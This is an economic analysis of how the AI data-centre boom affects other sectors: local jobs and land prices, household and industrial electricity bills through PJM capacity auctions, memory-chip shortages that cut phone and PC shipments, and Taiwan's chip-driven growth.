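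In a May 2026 paper, Bahar and Wright found 4,400 extra private-sector jobs and about 3 percent higher wages in the median county after six years. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they added more facilities and compared counties that got a data centre with counties where developers had announced one and cancelled it. They now put the gain at 100 to 200 jobs and find that house prices rose 2 to 5 percent but wages did not change. Counties with cancelled projects are a good comparison because developers had wanted to build there too. The much smaller result suggests other methods have mistaken growth in places that were already promising for the effect of data centres.

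Comparisons between counties can overstate national job gains. If 500 electricians leave one county for a data centre in another, the difference between the two counties grows by 1,000 jobs, but the country gains none. Bahar and Wright's earlier paper looked for such losses in neighbouring counties and found small gains instead. Many of the workers come from other states, though, and this test would miss losses there. Like the comparisons of oil counties, these studies also miss any effect of higher interest rates.

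Alvarez and colleagues use data that end in 2020, before the AI boom. They do not report results for manufacturing, so factories could have shrunk without it showing in the total. Their construction category covers firms that put up buildings but excludes the specialist contractors who employ most electricians and plumbers. These limits make the study weak evidence about whom the AI boom has displaced, though it is useful evidence about what a county gains from a data centre.

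### Land

A data centre needs a flat site with a large power connection, fibre and permission to build. Housebuilders and warehouse developers often want the same sites. The housing analyst Jon Brooks told Osmonbekov that a developer trying to build starter homes may struggle to outbid a technology company.

Northern Virginia has the densest cluster, with 292 of the 1,242 American data centres in the atlas that Bahar and Wright used. In Loudoun County, at its centre, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre for suitable land. At $2 million an acre and six houses to the acre, the land under each house costs about $333,000. A single-storey warehouse that covers 40 percent of its plot would need about $115 of land for each square foot of floor, roughly what the building itself costs. But if Van Nieuwerburgh's campus took up 100 acres, the land would cost $200 million, less than 3 percent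 of the campus's total cost. Farming could not earn enough to justify that price, so a farmer who owns such land makes the most money by selling it, and one who rents it has to move.

Competition for land is more local than competition for workers, because land cannot be moved. Alvarez and colleagues cite industry figures showing that land for data centres costs far more in Virginia, Chicago and Phoenix than in Iowa, Indiana or Minneapolis. A housebuilder 20 miles from the nearest large substation may never notice the boom. Bahar and Wright find a 2 to 5 percent rise in house prices, but they leave Northern Virginia and other old hubs out of their sample, so their result is weak evidence about the places where developers compete hardest for land.

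The shift in property investment has wider effects, because an apartment project that loses its investors can be anywhere in the country. Greg Friedman, head of the property investment firm Peachtree Group, estimates that about a third of new capital for commercial property goes to data centres, which make up only about 2 percent of the sector. He says apartment buildings used to attract more than their share of investment and now get only a proportionate share. Friedman thinks AI is a bubble, so he may be inclined to see its share as excessive.

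### How far the shortage of workers spreads

The United States spends a little over $2 trillion a year on construction and employs about 8 million people in it. Data centre construction, at October's annual rate of $105 billion, is about 5 percent of that spending. If it used as much labour per dollar as other construction, it would employ about 400,000 people, but the actual number is probably lower because so much of the cost is electrical equipment. Factory and office construction has also been falling, which frees some workers in the same trades. The country should therefore have enough carpenters and concrete crews, and the data centre boom mainly strains the supply of electricians, pipefitters and HVAC technicians.

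Oxford Economics found that building costs had risen more than 7 percent in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9 percent nationally. Shortages can spread between regions because workers travel. An electrician who leaves Ohio for a site in Virginia makes Ohio's shortage worse. The national gap between residential and non-residential electricians' pay suggests that the shortage of electricians has already spread in this way. The effect on building as a whole still looks regional and modest, but it would grow if housing recovered while data-centre construction stayed high.

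### Researchers and engineers

AI companies also compete for researchers, who take longer to train than electricians. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, and H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners, have become scarcer and far more expensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. When a company hires a professor, the university loses both a researcher and someone who trains new ones, which can make the shortage worse.

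Industry was hiring a growing share of AI researchers before the present boom. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new doctoral graduates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A hospital or a carmaker that wants a machine-learning engineer has to match the AI companies' pay or hire someone less experienced. The loss of these specialists will barely affect GDP because there are far fewer of them than construction workers, but it matters more for research that companies have little reason to fund.

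## Electricity: when data centres raise other users' bills

The electricians leave when a data centre opens, but the site then draws power day and night. A 200-megawatt campus like the one Van Nieuwerburgh describes, running at 70 percent of capacity, would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Data centres used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 9 to 17 percent, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Households and factories rely on the same power plants and lines as data centres, so a large new user changes their bills.

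### What a bill pays for

An electricity bill covers the energy itself, payments that keep enough power plants available, and the cost of wires and substations.

**Energy.** In most of the country, a grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and pays every plant the price of the last one it needs. In 2025 an average coal unit cost $31 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, a gas unit $47 and an oil unit $356 (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026, *Processing Power*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas). A new data centre may only make a gas plant run a little harder on a mild night, but on a hot evening when every gas plant is already running, it may bring an oil plant into use. Everyone buying in that hour then pays several times the usual price.

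**Capacity.** A plant that runs only a few days a year can't cover its costs from energy sales, so some grid operators also pay plants to be available at times of peak demand. In a capacity market, the operator forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. It pays every accepted plant the price of the highest accepted offer. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW, and plants that can supply exactly that much will stay open for $30 per MW per day. Some older plants will stay open for $300. If the need rises by 1 percent, the operator has to accept an older plant, and its yearly payments to all plants rise from about $1.1 billion to $11 billion.

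**Wires and substations.** Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 terawatt-hour (TWh), or a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so its grid charge is 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then adds 0.25 TWh of sales. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the utility spreads the same $100 million over 1.25 TWh, and the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility needs another $50 million a year of new grid and shares the cost among all its customers, the charge rises to 12 cents. A home that uses 10,000 kWh a year saves $200 a year in the first case and pays $200 more in the second. The charge stays the same if the new grid costs $25 million a year, which is 10 cents for each kWh the data centre buys.

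The total effect depends on all three parts of the bill. The 2-cent saving in the first case disappears if the data centre also raises energy and capacity prices by a total of 2 cents per kWh.

Watten and colleagues derive a more general condition. If companies can build new plants freely, lasting growth in demand lowers the average price as long as the running cost of the last plant plus the cost of adding enough capacity is less than the average price customers now pay. This has usually been true, because bills include many old fixed costs that more sales help to cover. It can stop being true when turbines and transformers are scarce and expensive, as they were in 2026.

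### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, and its territory includes northern Virginia. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices from PJM's last five main capacity auctions. The last column shows the cost to a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak and pays the auction price in full.

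| Year of delivery, from June | Price per MW per day | Yearly cost for the household |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 |

Price caps held down the last three auction results. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors the market, calculated that the 2026/27 auction would have cost about $3.2 billion more without the cap.

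Data centres account for nearly all of the recent growth in demand. PJM (2025) forecast a peak for 2027/28 about 5,250 MW higher than for the year before, and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centres. PJM's market monitor estimates how much they add to the cost of each capacity auction by recalculating the result without their demand. BTW Media reports that, on this basis, data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction (38 percent) and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions.

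These figures show how much less everyone would have paid without data centres, not that data centres are the only cause. In a tight market, removing 5,000 MW of air conditioning would lower the price as much as removing 5,000 MW of data centres, so shares calculated this way for every kind of use could add up to more than 100 percent. The $16.4 billion is also more than customers actually pay, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price, as Power Magazine explains.

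Of the $6.5 billion in customer costs that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for sites that developers had not yet built but might open by the delivery year, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. If those sites open late or never, households will have paid more for capacity that nobody needed.

The high prices have so far attracted little new supply. PJM (2026) reported that the July auction fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliability, even though the price reached the cap. PJM's *2028/2029 BRA Results Report* shows that only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW PJM bought came from new plants and upgrades. Most of the extra money is therefore a transfer from customers to the owners of existing plants, though some of it may keep old plants from closing.

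PJM's own methods may be part of the problem. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in it will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the AI industry, which has an interest in blaming something other than data centres. But modelling errors and data centres can both raise bills, because a model that overstates how much capacity a region needs increases the cost that every additional data centre imposes on other customers.

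### What studies of prices find

Kay and colleagues simulated the power market hour by hour from 2021 to 2025, using the costs of 3,368 coal, gas and oil units, and then repeated the simulation without data centres. They estimate that data centres have raised wholesale energy prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By late 2025 that came to about $0.50 to $2 per MWh, or $5 to $20 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kWh. The increase was about $5 per MWh in the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, but less than $1 in Texas, which has the second-most data-centre capacity and has built new supply faster than any other state.

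Their simulation does not allow companies to build power plants in response to the new demand, so it probably overstates the long-run effect on energy prices. It also leaves out capacity payments and grid charges. Kay and colleagues had to guess how hard data centres run, because operators don't publish the figures, and their guesses account for much of the range in their results.

Watten and colleagues found the opposite effect on retail prices. Doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. As in the county studies, developers' choice of location could distort a simple comparison, so the researchers based their estimate on the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centres tend to be built near the cables. The plan should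 have no other effect on today's electricity prices once population and GDP are taken into account.

Watten and colleagues conclude that growth in data centres lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. That estimate looks too large. Data centres added perhaps 2.5 percent to national electricity sales over the period, so even if every cost were fixed, the extra sales would lower the average price by only about 2.4 percent. Cheaper new plants could explain part of the gap, but highway mileage may also be related to prices in some other way, for instance because large states have more cheap land for power plants. When Watten and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, without using the highway plan, the effect was close to zero. The direction of their result is more believable than its size. Their data also end in 2024, before the high PJM prices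 reached customers' bills.

Two studies of smaller areas found increases. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, reports work by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt at the University of Southern California. They found that wholesale prices in 55 pricing zones rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data centre arrived. Residential prices were only 0.62 percent higher at a utility with twice as much data-centre capacity, less than $1 a month for a typical household. This retail effect appeared mainly at rural cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no clear effect at the investor-owned utilities that serve 68 percent of customers. Small utilities may be less able to protect themselves with long-term contracts. *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry*, a 2026 working paper from Georgia Tech, found that prices rose about 5 percent in counties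 that share their utility with few others, where the effect is easiest to see.

In the revised version of their county study, Alvarez and colleagues find that electricity prices rise only some time after data centres arrive. This lag is plausible because regulators take time to approve new rates.

| Study | What it compares | Period | Effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Simulated power markets with and without data centres | 2021–25 | Wholesale prices up 2–6% |
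| NCEA | Wholesale zones before and after a data centre arrives | 2020–25 | Wholesale prices up $3.44 per MWh |
| NCEA | Utilities as their data-centre capacity grows | 2015–25 | Residential prices up 0.62% per doubling |
| Watten and colleagues | States with more and less planned 1947 highway | 2015–24 | Residential prices down 3.5% per doubling |

Most of these results fit together. Data centres raise wholesale prices because they bring costlier plants into use, while their payments towards the grid hold retail prices down. Until 2024 the two effects roughly cancelled out for most households, but that balance depended on spare capacity, which is running out. Kay and colleagues project that by 2028 data centres will raise wholesale prices by about 20 percent if developers build a moderate share of what they have planned, and by 50 percent if they build all of it and run it at full capacity.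 Energy makes up about half of a retail bill, so these increases would add roughly 10 and 25 percent to bills before any saving on grid charges.

Data centres could raise household bills in Texas too. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 planned projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They estimated that the projects would raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $164 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kWh. Developers will probably not finish all of the projects, so this is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

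### Other causes of higher bills

Residential electricity prices rose for several years before data centres could have had much effect. From 2021 to 2024 average rates rose 5.2 percent a year, slightly less than other consumer prices. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, cited by Watten and colleagues, found the largest increases in the Northeast and on the West Coast. States where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases, but this is only a correlation, and cheap power may attract demand. Bates White, an economics consultancy, found no clear relationship between data centres and rate increases across states.

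California's prices rose nearly 40 percent over those years, mostly because utilities had to pay for wildfire damage and rebuild lines to make them safer. Kay and colleagues find that data centres added less than $0.75 per MWh to wholesale prices there. On the Gulf Coast, utilities add charges for years after a hurricane to recover the cost of repairs. Much of the American grid is also old, and replacing it costs money whether or not a data centre connects.

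Fuel costs matter most in the short run, and they increase the effect of data centres on electricity prices. Kay and colleagues find that data centres' impact on wholesale prices peaked in the summer of 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive. Gas plants often set the market price, and the extra plants that data centres brought into use had become more expensive to run. American gas exports normally tie the domestic price to world markets, where data centres are a tiny part of demand. Watten and colleagues note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz left American export terminals at full capacity, which cut that link. Domestic demand, including from data centres, then has more effect on the price of gas.

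*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, finds that average prices tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose faster in 2025, for reasons that differed between regions. The clearest case of data centres contributing is PJM, in the East, where E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that the Berkeley researchers' reassuring pattern did not hold. But even in PJM data centres explain only part of the rise. Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) reports that total wholesale costs had risen 46 percent, or about $18 billion, to $56.7 billion by August. The data centres' 9 percent share of that total is about $5 billion.

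### Heavy power users

Higher electricity prices do the most harm to factories that use a lot of power and sell at world prices. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap into steel, uses roughly 500 kWh per tonne, and an aluminium smelter uses about 14,000. An extra cent per kWh adds $5 to the cost of a tonne of steel, well under 1 percent of its price, and $140 to a tonne of aluminium, about 5 percent. Makers of chlorine and industrial gases are also heavily exposed. This is the squeeze from higher input costs in Corden and Neary's model, and the factories lose customers to foreign competitors who don't pay the higher electricity price.

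The same one-cent increase would cost Van Nieuwerburgh's campus about $12 million a year, which is small compared with the depreciation of its servers. A data centre can therefore pay far more than a smelter for a long-term contract with the same power plant.

Capacity charges can hurt steelmakers more than energy prices do. At PJM's auction prices, a mill that draws 100 MW at the peak would have paid about $1.1 million for 2024/25 and will pay about $11.9 million for 2028/29. If it makes a million tonnes a year, the increase adds almost $11 per tonne. The mill can avoid part of the charge by shutting its furnaces during the few hours when demand is highest. A smelter has less freedom to shut down, because the metal in its pots freezes if the power stays off for more than a few hours.

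Industrial customers also seem to face larger price increases than households. In the Georgia Tech study, industrial rates rose 6.6 percent and residential rates 3.6 percent, probably because large customers pay less towards local wires, so energy makes up more of their bill. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says the effects on electricity-intensive industries are beginning to show, but there is still little evidence of how much output they have lost.

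### Queues for connections, transformers and turbines

Some customers lose out because they have to wait for a connection. Before a large new user can connect, the utility must study its effect on the grid and often build a substation, and utilities generally take requests in order. Developers can apply in several places for one data centre, since applying costs little compared with the project. A food factory behind five such requests may wait years for power, even though most of those requests will never lead to a data centre.

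New power plants also have to queue, and Kay and colleagues put the wait to connect new supply at more than five years. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) followed counties after their first data centre opened and found little change in local generating capacity for about the first two years, and a response after roughly three. Prices can stay high during these delays even if investors respond as they should.

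Equipment is the other limit. S&P Global reported in 2025 that buyers of gas turbines were waiting as long as seven years and that costs had risen sharply. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes its capacity shortage to data-centre demand and global supply problems. Transformers are scarce too, so a utility in Maine that needs to replace an old one competes with a data-centre developer in Ohio, and the utility's customers pay the higher price. Studies that compare states or counties miss this cost, just as they miss the effect of higher interest rates.

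### Making data centres pay

As anger over bills has grown, regulators have started to write special tariffs for large users. Typical terms include a long contract, a minimum monthly bill and payment for the new substation. Watten and colleagues name Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have sought such commitments. The table uses the earlier example of a utility with $100 million of grid costs, but the utility now has to build $50 million a year of new grid for the data centre.

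| Arrangement | Grid charge for other customers, per kWh |
|---|---|
| No data centre, no new grid | 10 cents |
| Everyone shares the cost of the new grid | 12 cents |
| The data centre pays for the new grid and the ordinary charge too | 8 cents |
| The utility builds the new grid and the data centre never opens | 15 cents |
| The data centre never opens, but owes a minimum bill of $24 million | 12.6 cents |

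The minimum bill is 80 percent of the $30 million the data centre would have paid at 12 cents per kWh. A tariff can therefore protect other customers well if a project is cancelled and lower their bills if it goes ahead, but only if the contract covers nearly the whole cost. Rules often require less. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that a loophole has left customers with more than $4 billion in costs for connecting data centres.

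Even a perfect grid tariff would not stop data centres from raising wholesale electricity prices. In Zhou and colleagues' Texas model, data centres raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kWh, with 68 percent of the increase coming from wholesale prices and 32 percent from transmission. If data centres paid the entire transmission part, households would still pay about 1.1 cents more per kWh. Building new gas plants near the data centres would lower the increase more, to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centres from shared transmission costs would raise it to 1.87 cents.

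One proposed remedy is to make data centre developers bring or buy their own power. Seven large technology companies signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House in March 2026, but Kay and colleagues caution that it is unclear how such promises will turn into regulated charges. PJM's market monitor wants a firmer rule that would require new data centres either to bring their own generation or to have PJM buy it for them separately through 15-year contracts. Their demand would then no longer raise the price that everyone else pays in the main auction.

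This works only if the power is new. If a data centre signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, other customers lose that supply and have to replace it, probably at a higher price. Timing also matters, because a gas plant takes longer to build than a data centre.

PJM has taken some steps in this direction. It has asked the federal energy regulator to approve an extra auction to cover its capacity shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM says the plan depends on states to keep the costs from shifting to their retail customers. Its board has also proposed cutting power to data centres when supplies run short. That would reduce the need for new plants, because capacity payments cover only the hours of highest demand. Operators who promise customers constant service will resist it.

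Meanwhile, PJM's ordinary capacity auctions continue. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that in November state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction planned for December until it takes data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars.

Some developers plan to avoid the grid entirely by running their own gas turbines. This is the most straightforward way to keep data centres from raising other users' bills, because such a site adds nothing to its neighbours' capacity or grid charges. But the site still competes with utilities for turbines and gas, so other users bear part of the cost through higher prices for new power plants and fuel.

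## Chips and memory, and the boom in Taiwan

A small number of factories, mostly in East Asia, make the chips for data centre servers as well as for phones, laptops and cars. In 2026 the worst shortage was in memory, which comes in two main kinds. DRAM holds the data a program is using, and NAND flash stores files when the power is off. The three biggest memory manufacturers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

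### Why AI makes ordinary memory scarce

AI chips process data too fast for ordinary memory to keep up, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM. DRAM is made from silicon wafers, and a Micron executive said in May that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, a ratio that rises with each generation (Otto 2026, *Micron*).

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a week, and each yields one unit of ordinary DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM. If the factory moves 20 wafers to HBM, it makes 80 units of ordinary DRAM instead of 100, and fewer than 7 units of HBM. It still processes 100 wafers, but its total memory output falls by 13 percent. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM, so they take some of the 80 units too. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the technology market research firm IDC, describes the shift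 as a potentially permanent reallocation of the world's wafer capacity.

Buyers who feared running out have signed long contracts. Micron had 16 of them in June, most running from 2026 to the end of 2030 (*MU 3Q26 transcript*). IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Not all of that half goes to AI, since Micron's contracts include some with carmakers and consumer-electronics companies.

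Contracts make a shortage worse for buyers without them. Suppose factories can make 100 units and buyers want 110 at the old price. If all buyers shared the shortage, each would go without 9 percent of what they wanted. If contracts cover 50 units, the remaining buyers want 60 and can get only 50, so they go without 17 percent.

Manufacturers are building more capacity. Micron spent $19.6 billion on plants and equipment in the nine months to May 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. But a new memory plant takes two or three years to build and equip, and IDC expects the first new output to go to AI and servers.

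With supply nearly fixed, prices rose sharply. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. Some of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive HBM. But *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) puts the rise in DRAM and flash costs at more than 300 percent, so ordinary memory probably costs about four times as much too.

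Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. TrendForce, another research firm, expects DRAM to stay scarce through 2027 but thinks its price may stop rising in the second half of that year. It expects a surplus of flash, with prices falling from the spring, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Less than two months earlier, TrendForce had expected flash prices to rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, so the flash market may have turned quickly. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects even tighter supply in 2027 and 2028, but Micron earns more if customers believe this and sign contracts.

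The shortage also changes what the AI spending totals mean. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending rises 98 percent and then another 50 percent. At those rates, a company that spent $100 in 2025 would spend $198 in 2026, with $93 going to memory and $105 to everything else, including buildings, processors and power equipment. In 2027 it would spend $297, with memory rising to $202 and everything else falling to $95. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 memory revenue, so memory's share may be smaller. Even so, much of the growth in AI spending may be going to memory makers' profits instead of adding to the demand for electricians, land or power.

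### What phone, PC and car makers have lost

Micron's accounts give an unusually direct view of who is getting the chips. Micron (2026) reports revenue and gross margin for each part of its business, which is enough to calculate the cost of making the chips each group of customers bought. This cost is a rough guide to the quantity each group received.

| Micron's customers | Revenue, quarter to May 2025 | Revenue, quarter to May 2026 | Change in production cost |
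|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $4.9 billion | $25.3 billion | +62% |
| Phones and PCs | $3.3 billion | $11.5 billion | −39% |
| Cars and embedded devices | $1.1 billion | $4.6 billion | +17% |

Phone and PC makers paid Micron three and a half times as much in total as a year earlier, for chips that cost it about 40 percent less to make. Each bit of memory gets cheaper to make every year, so the quantity probably fell by less than 40 percent, but it almost certainly fell. Micron's gross margin on these chips rose from 24 to 87 percent, about the same as on its data-centre chips, so it now has little reason to move more capacity to servers, though its contracts may oblige it to. In October TrendForce still expected manufacturers to keep moving capacity to servers and thought the supply of PC memory might shrink in 2027, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

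Car and industrial customers received about as many chips as before, or slightly more, but paid around 3.5 times as much per dollar of production cost. They can afford it because memory is a small part of the price of their products. If a $40,000 car contains $150 of memory, the higher price adds $375, less than 1 percent. A carmaker can't sell the car without the memory, so it will pay almost any price.

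Makers of cheap phones have very little room to absorb the increase. In late 2025 IDC put memory at 15 to 20 percent of the parts cost of a mid-range phone. If a phone's parts cost $200, including $35 for memory, quadrupling the price of memory raises the total to $305. The maker then has to raise the phone's price, fit less memory or stop making it. Apple and Samsung have large cash reserves and secure memory a year or two ahead, and many of their customers pay in monthly instalments. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent. It expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8 percent in 2027, compared with 15.8 percent for Android phones.

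The table gives IDC's December 2026 forecast, using Gangwar's report and, for 2028, 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped (millions) | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 | 982 |
| Change | | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 | – |
| Phones under $200 (millions) | 533 | – | 180 | – |
| PCs shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 | – |
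| Change | | −13.9% | −11.2% | – |

The average phone price rises 28.7 percent in 2026, but this overstates how much more a given phone costs. Suppose a shop sells four phones at $120 and six at $680, an average of $456. If it stops selling two of the cheap ones, the average rises 18 percent to $540, although no phone's price has changed. In IDC's forecast, the number of phones priced above $200 rises from 734 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027, partly because models that used to cost less now cost more than $200.

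These forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025 IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a 5.2 percent fall in phone shipments and a price rise of at most 8 percent. By August it expected shipments to fall 16.7 percent. AI is not responsible for the whole decline. Before the shortage got worse, IDC expected PC shipments to fall 2.4 percent in 2026. Some 2026 sales also moved into late 2025, when shops stocked up ahead of the price rises.

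Neither IDC nor Counterpoint expects a year of unusually high phone sales by 2028, as there would be if people were only postponing their purchases. For every 100 phones that manufacturers shipped in 2025, Counterpoint expects 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). On that forecast, by the end of 2028 manufacturers will have made up none of the sales they missed in 2026 and 2027.

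The cheapest phones are probably gone for good. Manufacturers shipped about 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, but in February 2026 Popal and Jeronimo (2026) judged that this part of the market had become "permanently uneconomical" because memory prices are unlikely to return to their old level. If nearly all of these phones disappear by 2027, they account for about 55 percent of the 314 million phones lost between 2025 and 2027, so at most 45 percent of the lost purchases are only delayed. The delayed share is probably lower, because someone who starts replacing a phone every four years instead of every three doesn't buy an extra one later. It is likely to be higher for PCs, since companies eventually have to replace machines that fail, but IDC expects only a slight rebound in 2028.

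Most of the people who go without because of the shortage live outside the United States. IDC expects phone shipments to emerging markets to fall by more than 20 percent in 2026. The AI boom is the main cause of the shortage, but American investment and employment statistics would barely reflect the loss to a farmer in Kenya who can't find an affordable phone.

### Taiwan and the resource-boom model

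Much of the money spent on AI hardware ends up in Taiwan. Its factories make around 90 percent of the world's AI servers, and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, makes most of Nvidia's AI processors. Henry Storey, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Taiwan's economy grew at an annual rate of 15 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and may grow by up to 10 percent over the whole year. Semiconductors now make up more than a fifth of its GDP, up from about 15 percent a few years ago.

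Taiwan is a better place than the United States to test Corden and Neary's model, in which a boom draws workers away from other exporters and pushes up local prices. Taiwan's boom is many times larger relative to its economy than the American one, so its effects should be easier to see. The money also comes from abroad as export income, as it does in an oil boom.

**Wages.** Chipmakers pay about 40 percent more than the average employer, according to Reilly's *Semiconductors*, a 2023 paper for the University of Nottingham. Storey reports that makers of machinery, metals and chemicals struggle to match those wages. Taiwan's working population is also shrinking, so firms are competing for fewer graduates.

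The table shows how this has worked out over 26 years, with figures from *Statement Regarding The Economist's Piece “The Hidden Risks in Taiwan's Boom”* by Taiwan's central bank.

| Industry | Hourly pay, 1998–2024 | Output per hour | Labour cost per unit of output | Share of manufacturing, 1998 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic parts, including chips | +185% | +579% | −58% | 14.5% | 32.8% |
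| Computers and electronic products | +164% | +423% | −50% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Machinery | +58% | +40% | +13% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Basic metals | +60% | +8% | +49% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Textiles | +61% | +13% | +43% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

*The pay column is calculated from the next two. The bank gives pay growth of about 520 percent for electronic parts, but it added percentages where it should have multiplied: 6.79 × 0.42 is about 2.85, a rise of 185 percent.*

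Pay has not equalised between industries as the model assumes. It nearly tripled in electronic parts but rose only about 60 percent in metals and textiles, or less than 20 percent after inflation. Chip factories employ few people for their size and need specialists, so most workers can't move to one. Wages in the older industries still rose faster than productivity, which raised their costs as the model predicts. The increase was small in machinery, at 13 percent over 26 years.

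Reilly found that Taiwan's exports other than chips fell 1.8 percent between 2010 and 2020, while chips rose from 22 percent of exports to almost 40 percent. Storey reports that since 2022, exports other than chips and AI servers have dropped 40 percent, and factory output of those other goods has fallen similarly.

Taiwan's exports set a record in 2022, after the pandemic had raised demand for goods of all kinds, so some decline from that level was likely even without AI. Chinese manufacturers have also taken customers from Taiwan's makers of machinery, metals and chemicals, and would have done so anyway. Except for textiles, the older industries in the table kept nearly the same share of manufacturing until 2024, which would be surprising if chips had been crowding them out for decades.

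American tariffs make the recent figures even harder to interpret. From August 2025 the United States charged 20 percent on most Taiwanese goods, compared with 15 percent for Japan and South Korea, but exempted chips and servers. That policy alone would produce a two-speed economy, with machine-tool makers losing American orders while server makers gained them. Tariffs can't explain the flat decade before 2020 or the part of the fall that came before August 2025. A cleaner test would be to track sales of Taiwanese machinery to countries that didn't raise tariffs. If those sales fell as fast as sales to the United States, Chinese competition and higher costs in Taiwan would be more likely causes.

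Reilly found no boom in Taiwan's local services, so the spending effect seems to have been weak. He thinks workers held back their wage demands because employers could move production to China, so shareholders received most of the gains. The central bank's data are consistent with this, as employees' share of GDP fell from 48.2 percent in 1998 to 43.1 percent in 2024. But the share that covers wear and tear on equipment rose by 5.6 points, more than three times as much as operating profits' share, so a good part of the change comes from the chip industry's need for machinery.

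**Power, water and land.** During the 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigation for many rice farmers and paid them compensation, which left more water for factories and households. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. The government limits electricity price increases, so this demand is more likely to leave other firms with tighter supplies than with higher bills. Land is closer to the textbook case, in which competition raises prices. Reilly mentions very high property prices around Hsinchu, the centre of the chip industry, and the central bank lists companies' investment and new industrial parks among the reasons that house prices have reached new highs.

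Taiwan has not had a credit squeeze like the one that hurts American housebuilders, because the companies driving its boom can invest money they have already earned instead of competing for loans. The central bank forecasts that Taiwan's saving will exceed its investment by about 21 percent of GDP in 2026, and short-term interest rates averaged 1.1 percent from 2021 to 2025.

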